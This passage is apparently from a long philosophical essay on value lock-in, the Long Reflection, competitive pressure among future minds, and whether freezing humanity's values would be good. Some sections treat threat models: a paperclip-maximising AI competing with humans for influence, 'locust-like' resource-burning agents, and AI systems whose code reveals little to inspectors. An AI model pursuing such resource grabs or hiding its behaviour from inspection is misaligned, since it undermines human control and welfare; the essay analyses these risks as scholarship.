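Bostrom distinguishes two ways the pleasure-loving minds could lose. They could die out, or they could grow in number but become a tiny share of a faster-growing population. The second outcome would be much less bad. It would still defeat a plan to fix one set of values for all of humanity, though it might satisfy people who only wanted their own community to last.

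Bostrom's remedy is a global policy that changes which kinds of mind succeed, for example by taxing the minds that only work, subsidising the others, or forbidding people to create certain kinds. A single country could not do this, because it would have to pay for its subsidies while its rivals put everything into growth. He concludes that only coordinated control could prevent such a future under certain conditions, mainly that the traits people value put their holders at a lasting disadvantage. He presents that disadvantage as a possibility and does not try to prove it.

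Bostrom defines a singleton as a single decision-making power at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. It need not be a government. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) suggests that one could also form if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or if everyone adopted a moral code that included favouring others who followed it. A Long Reflection that persuaded everyone would therefore create a singleton without conquest. But the singleton would last only as long as the agreement did, and a few dissenters with a competitive advantage could eventually undo it.

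### A floor under the probability

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of them, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

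Someone who gives each of these a 50 per cent chance should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more, provided that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. That minimum falls below 1 per cent if she is 80 per cent confident that each condition would hold even if the earlier ones failed. That confidence may be hard to justify, because a world that had failed to form a government might be bad at other kinds of coordination too.

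The result is a lower bound because a condition might hold without anyone using it. For instance, a world government could let competition continue. Assadi's formula also doesn't measure how long the conditions would last, and a freeze would require at least one of them to hold for as long as the freeze was supposed to last.

### World government

A world government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to results nobody wants. The largest units of organisation have grown over time, from single cells to animals to animal societies, and from small bands of foragers to cities, empires and superpowers. This is some reason to expect a world government, but no state has ever ruled the world. Even if one ruled for a million years before breaking up, that would be only about a thousandth of the time that Earth may still support life.

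Countries might create a world government voluntarily. Their elites already agree on some matters, such as restricting human cloning, but international bodies can rarely use force against states that defy them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, relies mainly on offering or withholding help with civilian nuclear power. Assadi adds that the unifying force could be a movement that doesn't exist yet. In the year 600, someone asking who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed Islam.

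Conquest is the other route, and it might follow if one country's growth suddenly sped up. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent with industrialisation. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent today to perhaps 95 per cent. If "similar" means the same growth relative to everyone else, the figure should be about 75 per cent, because the ratio of Britain's economy to the rest of the world's rose about seventeenfold. This might still be enough for conquest, unless the losers had nuclear weapons. Several countries might also speed up together, as Assadi acknowledges, and leave the balance of power much as it was.

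### Agreement between rivals

Independent groups can sometimes restrain competition without a government above them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, numbered their fishing spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. Each fisher had a reason to report anyone who took his spot, so they didn't need outside police. Countries also limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

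Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why rivals often fail to agree even when agreement would benefit both. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both would do better with any settlement that gave the first between 50 and 70. But if each privately believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 65 by fighting, and no division of the territory can give both that much.

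Even if both countries agree about the odds, the weaker one may fear that its neighbour will take 60 now and use the extra strength to demand more later. Technology might help with both problems. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders prove their resolve. Countries could also deposit money they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it.

But a jointly built machine can contain hidden tricks. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked trustworthy but wasn't. The winning program could misidentify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, which would have let a country take credit for dismantling fakes. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, an inspector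 may learn little from their code about what they will do.

Coordination would also become easier if people came to want the same things. Greater wealth might help too, because people who already have plenty gain less by taking more. But both effects depend on what future minds are like. A mind that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would have just as much reason to fight for more after it became wealthy.

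Alanya's fishers could see each other's boats, but an agreement to maintain a freeze would have to include everyone capable of starting a successful rival and remain in force between people who might live many light years apart.

### When defence is easier than attack

If defenders could hold out against much stronger attackers, a society could live by its values without worrying about how well it competed. The Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, were once in this position because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The people of North Sentinel, one of the Andaman Islands, still live by foraging, but Indian law, rather than the sea, now keeps outsiders away, so their way of life depends partly on the goodwill of a far stronger society.

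Some people expect space to restore the old protection from competition. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that if defence is easier than attack there, whoever first settles a star system might be able to keep it indefinitely. After tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe should also carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. A society could compete hard until its territory was safe, then live by its own values.

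In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident defence will beat offence in space, which seemed to surprise him. One reader of the talk put the chance of this at about 80 per cent. The same reader mentioned vacuum decay as a possible exception. This is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, so defences would be useless if a small group could trigger it.

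Defence also protects only what a society already holds. Suppose people spend a million years on a Long Reflection while a breakaway group launches ships at a tenth of the speed of light. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so the group could settle most of it before the reflection ended. If defence were stronger than attack, the others could not then take that territory from the group. A defensive advantage would therefore protect the results of a reflection only if nobody left early, and stopping people from leaving would take coordination or force.

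### Whether loyal AI would make values equally competitive

These worries assume that some values give their holders an advantage. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, suggests why that advantage might largely disappear. A parent can hire a guard much stronger than she is to protect her children. Similarly, if people could have capable, loyal AI systems do all their competing for them, what they wanted resources for might not affect how well they competed.

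Suppose an AI that wants only to make paperclips controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same amount of resources as the AI. Each group could copy whatever the AI did to gain influence, such as investing in a certain industry or building ships. By symmetry, the humans should then expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence. They would not need to know yet what they wanted, because they could pursue what Christiano calls flexible influence and decide later how to use it.

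Finnveden and colleagues' argument supports the same conclusion. They hold that AGI could pursue almost any set of values competently. If so, selection between values would weaken, and a society with fixed values could compete about as well as one whose values kept changing.

This also suggests a way to protect a Long Reflection without stopping competition. People could leave earning money and fighting wars to their AI systems, and reflect in safety until they knew how to use what the systems had gained. The plan would work only if competition did not affect the reflection. AI could shield people from attack much more easily than from persuasion, because people who cut themselves off from everyone trying to influence them would also lose the conversations that reflection needs.

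However, equal competitiveness would preserve whatever mixture of values existed when it began, rather than freeze the whole world on the best ones. Bad values would keep their share too, including the paperclip maker's 1 per cent.

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to serve as a default, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that engineers might learn to build capable AI before they can make it loyal. For example, a technique that could only produce AI that makes paperclips would not help people who want something else.

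A freeze could also fail even with loyal AI. Humans need air, food and an environment free of plagues, so an opponent that needed none of these could make threats that humans could not make in return. A group with 1 per cent of the resources might also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of them. The majority could not credibly make the same threat, because it wants the world to survive.

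People also want to enjoy some of their resources now. If the humans in Christiano's example saved only a tenth of their wealth for the long run and the AI saved everything, the AI's share of long-run influence would rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, and he is right if the humans never touch their savings again. But if savings earned 5 per cent a year and the humans spent a fifth of that return while the AI spent nothing, the humans' wealth would grow at 4 per cent a year and the AI's at 5 per cent. Even starting from the original 99-to-1 split, the AI would overtake them in about 480 years.

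Carlsmith is most worried about values he calls "locust-like", which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. An agent with such values might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Over a journey of a million years, that means arriving about 10,000 years earlier. Even the paperclip maker would not willingly burn a galaxy for that, since it wants something left to turn into paperclips.

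Ordinary rivals in such a race would all gain by agreeing to slow down, but the locust would not, because it likes burning galaxies. Agreement, the usual remedy for wasteful competition, would therefore fail, and other people would have to stop locusts from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require this, though he finds the idea of a power strong enough to do it frightening. Christiano is more cheerful on a related point, saying that a large majority could simply stop a minority from doing something bad.

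Carlsmith also mentions a disadvantage that applies to any freeze. Agents that don't mind if their successors have different values can skip the effort of preventing it. A society committed to fixed values would have to inspect every new AI system and every colony, while its rivals could copy themselves freely and use whatever design worked best. This might not matter if inspection took very little time and effort, but if it delayed every new settlement by even a few years, the society could lose many races for unclaimed stars.

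### Stopping rebels and ships

A society that dominated all others could forbid such races instead of having to win them. Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill as saying that AI might let international organisations or private actors gain more power than anyone has had since the East India Company, which in effect ruled large parts of India. He thinks conquest may well be the most likely way for one set of values to become dominant worldwide. No competing values would then remain to dislodge it. Finnveden and colleagues describe a less violent route, in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

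Rebellion might then be very hard. Past rulers depended on soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd, but AI police that really shared the institution's values would have no reason to refuse. The institution could also keep ordinary people from acquiring dangerous weapons. It might still split if its parts interpreted those values differently, as the stored founders might when judging the case of Mara's copies.

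Stopping people from leaving could be harder still. Suppose one ship in a thousand secretly carries dissenters, and inspectors catch 99.9 per cent of those. Out of a billion launches, about a thousand ships of dissenters would escape, and any of them might found a rival civilisation. A colony 100 light years away would wait at least 200 years for a reply from Earth, so the institution would have to send loyal guardians with every expedition instead of relying on orders from home.

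Even complete control of human civilisation might not last forever. Hanson expects any power that ruled Earth's civilisation to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is an objection to a freeze meant to last forever, though not to one meant to last a million years. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the whole problem would start again each time civilisations from different planets met. A civilisation that had banned invention to protect its values would be at a disadvantage against one that had not.

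The expansion of the universe would eventually end such meetings. By then a central authority could not reach distant groups of galaxies either, so any agreement on values would have to survive separately in each group.

### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

Hanson argued in 2022 that MacAskill had mixed up two ways values might stop changing. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and enforces its own values. In the other, competition in a stable environment continues until the fittest values have become the most common, which could end value change without anyone taking over or choosing the result.

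Hanson thinks the first is unlikely. Living forever does not help anyone take over the world, and he notes that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, though bacteria compete fiercely. He thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book might lead to a takeover, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he has long been sceptical of such scenarios. But a takeover might not require such an AI. A country might pull ahead over several decades, or a coalition might agree to rule together, though these slower routes would at least give others time to resist.

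Hanson also objects to MacAskill's remedy, which is enough central control to protect a Long Reflection and to stop the most warlike or fertile culture from winning first. He argues that any central organisation, or worldwide mob, strong enough to do this could also fix its own values permanently. He accepts that competition might make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central regulation would make them converge much faster. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He accuses MacAskill of overlooking the danger of central control, not of having this motive.

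Assadi shares much of this concern. He quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would have no outside society to show them a better way to live. Assadi also suspects that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future may achieve little. Someone who fears such a future probably believes that competition has shaped history more than leaders' decisions, so they should doubt that a decision to build a world government would turn out as intended.

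Neither argument shows that uncontrolled competition would be safer. If Carlsmith is right about locusts, a world without central power could lose most of what people value even if nobody became a tyrant. But the two dangers might call for different amounts of force. An authority that only prevented launches and the creation of locust-like minds could leave people free to argue, vote and change their values. An authority that enforced a content freeze would have to control these activities too. In either case, people who had given up their weapons to protect the reflection could not easily stop the authority from ending it early.

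## Whether ending value change would be good

Suppose the authority that protects a Long Reflection never abuses its power, and the inquiry ends after ten thousand years with nearly everyone accepting the result. Even if AI guardians could then keep the chosen values in force for as long as anyone likes, people would still have to decide whether to let the guardians do so.

### The argument for a freeze

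The argument for letting them has four premises.

1. The values people have chosen are the best ones.
2. Without a freeze, people will eventually hold other values.
3. People with other values will make the future worse.
4. A freeze would do less harm than the changes it prevented.

History supports the second premise, since hardly any society has kept its values for long. The third follows from the first as long as people act on their values, because any change from the best values is a change for the worse. The fourth is most plausible early on, when nearly everyone agrees and the guardians have few dissenters to restrain.

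Leaving values free to change would also be risky. Even if humanity adopted the best values, they might later be replaced by others that spread by luck, or because they made their holders richer or more numerous.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar worry with MacAskill, that if moral progress is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, another thousand years of change might undo our gains. MacAskill agreed that we are probably doing better than average and that we could have missed out on the abolition of slavery or democracy. But he denied that moral change is generally a random walk, because many forces influence what people believe.

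Patel's worry also assumes more than a random walk. If a society is as likely to improve as to get worse at each step, then on average it will stay where it is. It will get worse on average only if something keeps pulling it back towards the average, or if it is already as good as it can be. So this argument for a freeze also depends on premise 1.

One objection to Ammann's argument was that learning changes only shallow values and leaves the basic ones fixed. If all good moral change were like this, people could freeze their basic values and keep learning facts without losing anything worthwhile. However, people often don't know which of their values are basic. A man who has always defended his family's honour may not find out whether he cares more about the honour or about his daughter until she marries a stranger. If he had frozen his values before the wedding, he might have frozen the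 wrong one as basic.

The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 1, and in practice on how confident people can be that the search is finished. A freeze prevents losses if the chosen values are the best, but otherwise it prevents corrections. If a permanent mistake would be ten times as bad as the changes a freeze would prevent, people should freeze their values only when they are more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure that they have found the best ones.

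### Societies that were sure of themselves

MacAskill doubts that people can be so sure, because thoughtful people have often been very confident of terrible moral views. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, MacAskill adds the example of Kant, who was an early supporter of democracy and international cooperation but thought that women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill thinks Bentham and Mill did much better. Both supported votes and education for women, and Bentham saw nothing wrong with homosexuality. But even they held views on colonialism that MacAskill calls distasteful.

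Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that our own society is probably doing something seriously wrong without knowing it. The first is that most other societies have done so. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. The second is that there are many ways we could be wrong. If 30 common practices each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being terrible, the chance that at least one of them is terrible is 79 per cent. A post about the paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) adds that most of us are unsure whether to eat meat or how much to give to charity, which would be odd if we had perfect moral knowledge.

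A defender of the freeze can reply that none of these societies had carried out a Long Reflection. Athens had a few generations of moral philosophy, written largely by men who benefited from slavery. Reflection might also address the items on Williams's list one by one. If it reduced the chance of error for each practice from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one terrible mistake would fall to about 3 per cent.

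But people would need some way to tell that reflection had worked this well. One sign might be a long period without any major moral revision. Suppose each century has the same chance of bringing one, and the surveyors begin with no idea what that chance is. By a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after *n* centuries without a revision, the chance of another *m* without one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 50 centuries without a revision, the chance of 50 more is about one in two, and the chance of another million years is about 0.5 per cent.

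A survey of values might eventually be complete, because some searches do run out of things to find. Explorers first sighted Antarctica in 1820, and nobody expects to discover another continent, since satellites have photographed the whole Earth. But people surveying values wouldn't know how much there was to search. If they found nothing new for a long time, that might only be because they had all learned from the same sources.

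Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asks anyone who doubts that freezing today's values would be a tragedy to imagine that the Romans had frozen theirs. One commenter on the essay objects that the present is better than Rome only by our standards, and that no neutral procedure exists for letting values develop, so anyone who chooses a procedure already favours some values over others. That is probably right, but a slave in a Roman mine also had good reasons to object to Rome's values, and a successful freeze would have kept the slaveholders' values in force forever despite such objections.

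### Whether ethics has a last step

People can finish a search for the best values only if there are best values to find. *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) describes ethics as a way of solving problems, with no final state to reach.

In Kitcher's account, our distant ancestors lived in small groups, much as chimpanzees do. They could respond to one another's wishes but often didn't, and the quarrels that followed took a lot of time to settle. At some point people began agreeing on rules, probably about sharing food and not starting fights. The rules let them cooperate more, divide their work and trade with their neighbours. People then came to want more than food and safety. Some also came to have much more than others, although the earliest rules were meant to keep everyone equal.

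Kitcher compares this with transport. Motor vehicles made travel faster but created a need for better roads, traffic signals, driving lessons and insurance. Engineers make progress by solving such problems, without getting closer to a perfect transport system. Kitcher thinks ethics improves in the same way and "is never finished". If he is right, premise 1 is false however long people search, and freezing values would stop people from revising them to deal with new problems.

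Kitcher's main historical example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote the contract but felt uneasy about it, and after much reflection and discussion he became a lifelong opponent of slavery. Kitcher finds no moment when Woolman detected that slavery was wrong, as Röntgen detected X-rays by seeing a screen glow. Woolman's contemporaries saw similar sales and were untroubled. A long argument with people who disagreed changed his mind, and eventually the minds of many others, even though the argument left out the slaves.

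Supporters of a freeze could answer that some technologies eventually stop changing much. The safety pin has changed very little since it was patented in 1849. Kitcher also expects a few general truths to survive all future progress, such as that it is right to tell the truth and wrong to initiate violence, and a society could freeze those. But he thinks people may never finish working out the exceptions, and a society would most want guidance from its values in the hard cases.

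A more important weakness here is how Kitcher decides what counts as improvement when the aims of ethics conflict. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues agree that ethical progress means improving on an existing state, but they question his way of settling such conflicts. Suppose a reform lets talented people achieve more but makes a society less equal. Kitcher would judge it partly by whether it served what he considers the original purpose of ethics, making people respond to one another's needs. O'Connor and colleagues see no reason why the oldest purpose should have this authority. They also doubt that he has identified it correctly, since people can cooperate for their own benefit without altruism.

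Kitcher adds that his proposals are coherent and continue our existing ethical tradition. O'Connor and colleagues reply that many horrible codes are also coherent, and that having to start from existing practice does not make staying close to it good.

This criticism seems to support freezing values, because if nobody can tell progress from mere change, a society that stops changing may not be giving up much. But it equally weakens the claim that later changes would be losses. People can often recognise a problem without agreeing on an ideal. Woolman could see that something was wrong with selling a woman without a complete theory of justice. Kitcher's account is most persuasive about cases like this, and a freeze would stop people from acting on similar discoveries if they conflicted with the fixed values.

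### One generation's power over the rest

A freeze might be unjust even if it preserved good values. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Contraception, in his example, gives living people power over whether later ones will exist. Normally every generation shapes the next one and rebels against the one before. But Lewis thought that if one generation could make its descendants into whatever it pleased, those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, even if they had wonderful machines.

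If 10 billion people fixed values for the next million years, and another 10 billion people were born every century, each person who took part in the decision would be choosing for 10,000 who did not. The later generations might all approve, but their approval would be poor evidence that the choice was fair, because the decision would have shaped what they approved of.

One reply is that parents have always shaped their children, and children raised without guidance would only pick up their values from somewhere else. Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* makes the related argument that someone whose creator chose his motives can still act freely, because his motives and reasoning are part of what his freedom consists of. Lewis, as a Christian, believed that God made human beings, and he did not conclude that they were God's slaves. But on most Christian accounts God's creatures can rebel,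 whereas a freeze is meant to prevent any successful rebellion.

Lewis distinguished the control he feared from traditional education, in which teachers passed on a morality that they also had to obey. He called this shared morality the Tao and believed that Confucius, the Stoics and Jesus had all taught parts of it. He expected planners who thought they could manufacture values to follow their own impulses, because they would have no such standard. This is a strong objection to a ruler who designs obedient subjects, but it applies less to people who spend ten thousand years looking for the best values and then live by what they find.

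Some of Lewis's views favour a freeze. He thought people could no more invent a new value than a new primary colour, and he considered it idiotic to keep an open mind about the foundations of morality. But he also thought the Tao could develop. The LitCharts study guide to *The Abolition of Man* quotes his example of the Confucian rule not to treat others as you would not want to be treated, which became the Christian rule to treat them as you would want to be treated. Lewis considered this a real advance, because anyone who accepted the old rule would recognise the new one as an extension of it. A strict freeze on the Confucian rule would have prevented that advance. If a freeze allowed extensions, someone would have to decide which changes qualified, and that person would have much of the power Lewis feared.

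Carlsmith also points out that many people value tolerance, pluralism and helping those who disagree with them. Freezing those values would give later generations more room, but it would be a more limited freeze, since people could still change many of their other values.

### Change that every generation approves

None of these objections makes unguided change safe. Suppose each generation changes 1 per cent of its values, and every value is equally likely to change each time. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, less than 2 per cent of the original values would be left. Each generation might approve of its children's changes, even though the first generation would be horrified by the outcome. By the first generation's standards, this would still be value drift.

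The first generation's horror may not be good evidence that the change was bad. Many ancient Athenians would have been horrified by a society without slaves, but that is no reason to bring slavery back. The horror would be better evidence if it came from people who had completed a Long Reflection and understood why their descendants had changed. Even then, they might be missing something their descendants had learned.

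MacAskill thinks it is dangerous either to freeze values or to leave them alone. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if humanity is going to lock in some values anyway, open-minded and exploratory ones would be better than narrow-minded ones. Removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better still, but he does not think leaving everything alone would achieve that, since the most warlike ideologies might then win. He thinks people would have to fix some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in, which he calls the "lock-in paradox" (quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*).

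Drift could also freeze values by accident. A society whose values kept changing at random might eventually adopt some that forbade further change, and it could then be stuck with them as firmly as if someone had planned it. People who oppose a freeze because they want the future to stay open therefore have a reason to guard against some kinds of change.

### The minds under the ice

Suppose a society concludes after its Long Reflection that only beings capable of pleasure or pain matter, and freezes its values. Three thousand years later, its miners find minds living under the ice of a distant moon. The minds are networks of mineral threads, and each thought takes them a year. They remember, plan, and argue with one another. They would rather go on living, but they feel nothing. The miners want to take the ice, which would kill the minds.

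The frozen values clearly allow the miners to take the ice, whereas the problem with Mara's copies was that the stored rule didn't clearly cover them.

Opponents of the freeze will say this is the kind of mistake they feared. Kitcher thinks the debate over slavery was badly distorted because it left out the slaves, and the minds under the ice could not take part in a debate that ended before anyone found them. A miner who came to think they mattered could not get the values changed, since the guardians would treat her view as drift, so the minds could die without anyone being cruel or careless.

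Defenders can answer that the story doesn't show the frozen values are wrong. If the survey was complete, people must already have considered minds that had plans but no feelings, and found good reasons to leave them out. A chess program pursues a goal too, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to switch one off in the middle of a game. A society that never froze its values might also treat the minds badly. Europeans who reached the Americas were free to revise their values, and many enslaved the people they met. Openness to changing values can also make a society easier to exploit. For example, a company could build machines to plead for the right to vote and then tell them how to vote.

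Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the minds matter, and that a society free to change its values would get the answer right half the time either way. It would have a 5 per cent chance of saving minds that mattered and a 45 per cent chance of giving up the ice for nothing. Openness would be worthwhile if killing minds that mattered was more than nine times as bad as losing the ice, which is probably true for a civilisation with thousands of other moons to mine.

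But the same openness might lead the society to stop caring about beings that do feel pain, and there could be trillions of those. If the minds under the ice were the only surprise the society ever met, freezing its values might still be better. More surprises would strengthen the case against freezing them. If the society met or built 20 new kinds of mind that its values ignored, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of mattering, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one did.

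The society could reduce this danger by freezing some doubt along with its values. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, MacAskill also argues that people should treat moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. Nobody should drink a beer that has a 1 per cent chance of being poisoned, even if it will probably be delicious. Similarly, guardians who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that unfeeling minds matter might decide to leave the ice alone. But the values would be completely frozen only if the guardians could never raise that figure, even after a thousand years of conversation with the minds.

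### When to stop looking

Since people can never be certain that they have found the best values, they need some other way to decide when to stop looking. The time itself costs very little. If humanity could last a billion years, waiting 10,000 years would use up only 0.001 per cent of it. But suppose the arrangement that protects the search has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing in any century. The chance that it collapses at some point in 10,000 years is

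1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

If a collapse would destroy the whole future, the risk costs about 9,500 times as much as the delay.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) makes a similar comparison using the number of lives humanity could create. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, and that each could power computers performing 10^42 operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, the supercluster could support about 10^38 simulated people at once. Delaying its settlement by a century would therefore mean about 10^38 fewer lives. Even if each star supported only 10 billion biological humans, a one-second delay would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

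Bostrom concludes from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By this reckoning, the 9.5 per cent risk from a 10,000-year search is as bad as a delay of about 95 million years. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that Bostrom's phrase properly refers to the loss from delay, though people often use it for the loss from extinction.

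The search would have to improve the future enough to make up for its risk. If people have a 90.5 per cent chance of getting through the 10,000 years safely, the values they find must make the future at least 10.5 per cent better, on average, than the values they could have adopted at the start. For example, if the earlier values would have led to a future 50 per cent as good as the best possible one, the later values would need to lead to a future more than 55 per cent as good.

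People could also decide again every century whether to keep searching. They should continue as long as they expect another century to improve the future by more than about 0.1 per cent. If the first century improves it by 1 per cent, and each later century adds 5 per cent less than the one before, they should stop after about 45 centuries. In practice they could only guess at these gains, and a society that enjoyed searching might guess too high.

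The most doubtful assumption behind this comparison is that stopping the search would end the risk. If a freeze had the same 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing in each century, people would gain no safety by stopping, and the only downside of searching would be a tiny loss from delay. The comparison therefore depends on the difference between the two risks, which nobody knows. People could also stop searching without freezing their values. They could begin settling other stars and still allow later generations to reconsider those values, although some of what the settlers did might be hard to undo.

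The risk might not stay constant either. If it fell by a tenth each century, like the risk to a freeze that grows safer with age, it would total only about 1 per cent, and the search would need to improve the future by only about that much. The required improvement would be about the same if the risk stayed constant but a collapse destroyed only a tenth of the future's value. But if the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent per century and the search took MacAskill's million years, the chance of finishing safely would be about one in 22,000. To keep the total risk at 9.5 per cent over that time, people would have to reduce the risk per century to one in 100,000.

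Bostrom's comparison also assumes that each additional good life adds as much value as the last, and that a life matters equally whenever it occurs. He thinks much the same conclusion follows if only a significant part of what matters adds up in this way. But someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway might reasonably refuse to wait 10,000 years. Although she need not regret the lives that a delay prevents, she has a strong reason to want progress soon if it could save living people from dying of old age. This objection would be weaker if people had already learned to prevent ageing before the reflection began.

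The search might also take much less than 10,000 years. Soares prefers a short reflection if that is enough, and suggests that uploaded humans or AI systems could do much of the thinking. If they did 10,000 years of work in ten years, the risk of collapse would fall from 9.5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Working faster would help with arguments and calculations, but it would still take seventy years to learn how children raised under a new value feel about it at seventy, unless the children were also simulated.

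## What could be fixed short of freezing values

A society that stops searching for the best values could fix some things without fixing all its values. It could make only a procedure permanent, agree on rules that expire, divide its resources among people who disagree, or forbid a few outcomes forever. None of these options requires people to have found the best values, so they could work even if premise 3 is false.

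### Fixing the procedure

Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution capable of blocking all unwanted change could still allow the kinds of change it approves of. It might protect itself against coups and propaganda, for example, but let people change their society's values by voting or through moral reflection. Under such a process freeze, even the most basic values can change.

People can use a procedure to abolish that same procedure. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The vote was 444 to 94, well over the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, but the Communist deputies were by then in prison, in hiding or abroad. In response, West Germany's 1949 constitution protected human dignity, democracy and the federal system from any amendment.

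They faced a small version of MacAskill's lock-in paradox, in which people have to fix some things to keep the rest open. According to the passages in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he would protect certain forms of free speech because he thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy. He also wants to prevent smaller lock-ins and encourage countries to experiment with different political systems.

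The paradox leaves open how much to fix. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* complains that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and takes little interest in institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. This is a real gap because a process freeze consists almost entirely of institutions. A later essay in the same series on Crooked Timber objects that he pays too little attention to conscience. A nun who has taken permanent vows, for instance, may not regard her faith as a hypothesis. She could live under rules protecting other people's right to disagree with her, but not under rules requiring her to be "morally exploratory" herself. So a process freeze will probably meet less resistance if it fixes what people may do to one another but not what attitudes they hold.

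### Whether a fixed procedure also fixes its results

Suppose two colonies both require a two-thirds majority to change a law. One starts out allowing people to build digital servants, and the other starts out forbidding it. If 60 per cent of people in each colony come to favour the ban, neither law will change. The colonies will have the same procedure and the same opinions, but their laws will differ because they started with different ones. A simple majority rule would give both colonies the ban, but it would also let 51 per cent of voters abolish the procedure, which the two-thirds threshold was meant to prevent.

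Even under simple majority voting, whoever sets the order of votes may decide the outcome. Suppose three equally large groups must choose between settling the stars now, waiting a century and never leaving. The first group ranks the options in that order. The second prefers waiting, then never leaving, then going now. The third prefers never leaving, but if people must go, it would rather get it over with than wait. Two groups out of three then prefer going now to waiting, two prefer waiting to never leaving, and two prefer never leaving to going now. If people vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. A constitution that fixed the order of votes would therefore also fix the outcome, even though its text wouldn't state it.

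In their Forethought essay on convergence and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the same method of bargaining can give very different results before and after people become rich. Today many people might happily give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life. Once everyone had such a life, the same people might want galaxies, and they would be much harder to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish procedures for giving everyone what they want from procedures for pooling everyone's best guesses about what is right. If most people want cheap meat but suspect that factory farming is wrong, the farms would stay under the first kind of procedure but might close under the second.

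A society that let its values change only through moral reflection would face similar choices, because it would have to decide what counts as reflection. Ruth's two arguments about impartiality suggest that even the order of the reading list could affect the result.

Every procedure favours some results, but some do so much more strongly than others. Plato's rule, which lets any objector block a change, comes close to a content freeze. A rule that lets ordinary majorities change almost everything except free speech and regular elections leaves far more outcomes likely, so it locks in much less on Finnveden and colleagues' definition. People could test a procedure before making it permanent by asking whether the same voters, with the same information, would reach the same laws from different starting points. If they would not, the procedure favours whichever laws were in place at the start.

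### Commitments that expire

People who can't agree on a permanent rule may still agree on a temporary one. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) compares humanity to travellers who don't know where they should be going but can still climb to higher ground and look around. He contrasts this approach with utopianism, which aims at a finished design for society, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, very little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments win over time. It also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, so a viatopia would contain a modest process freeze.

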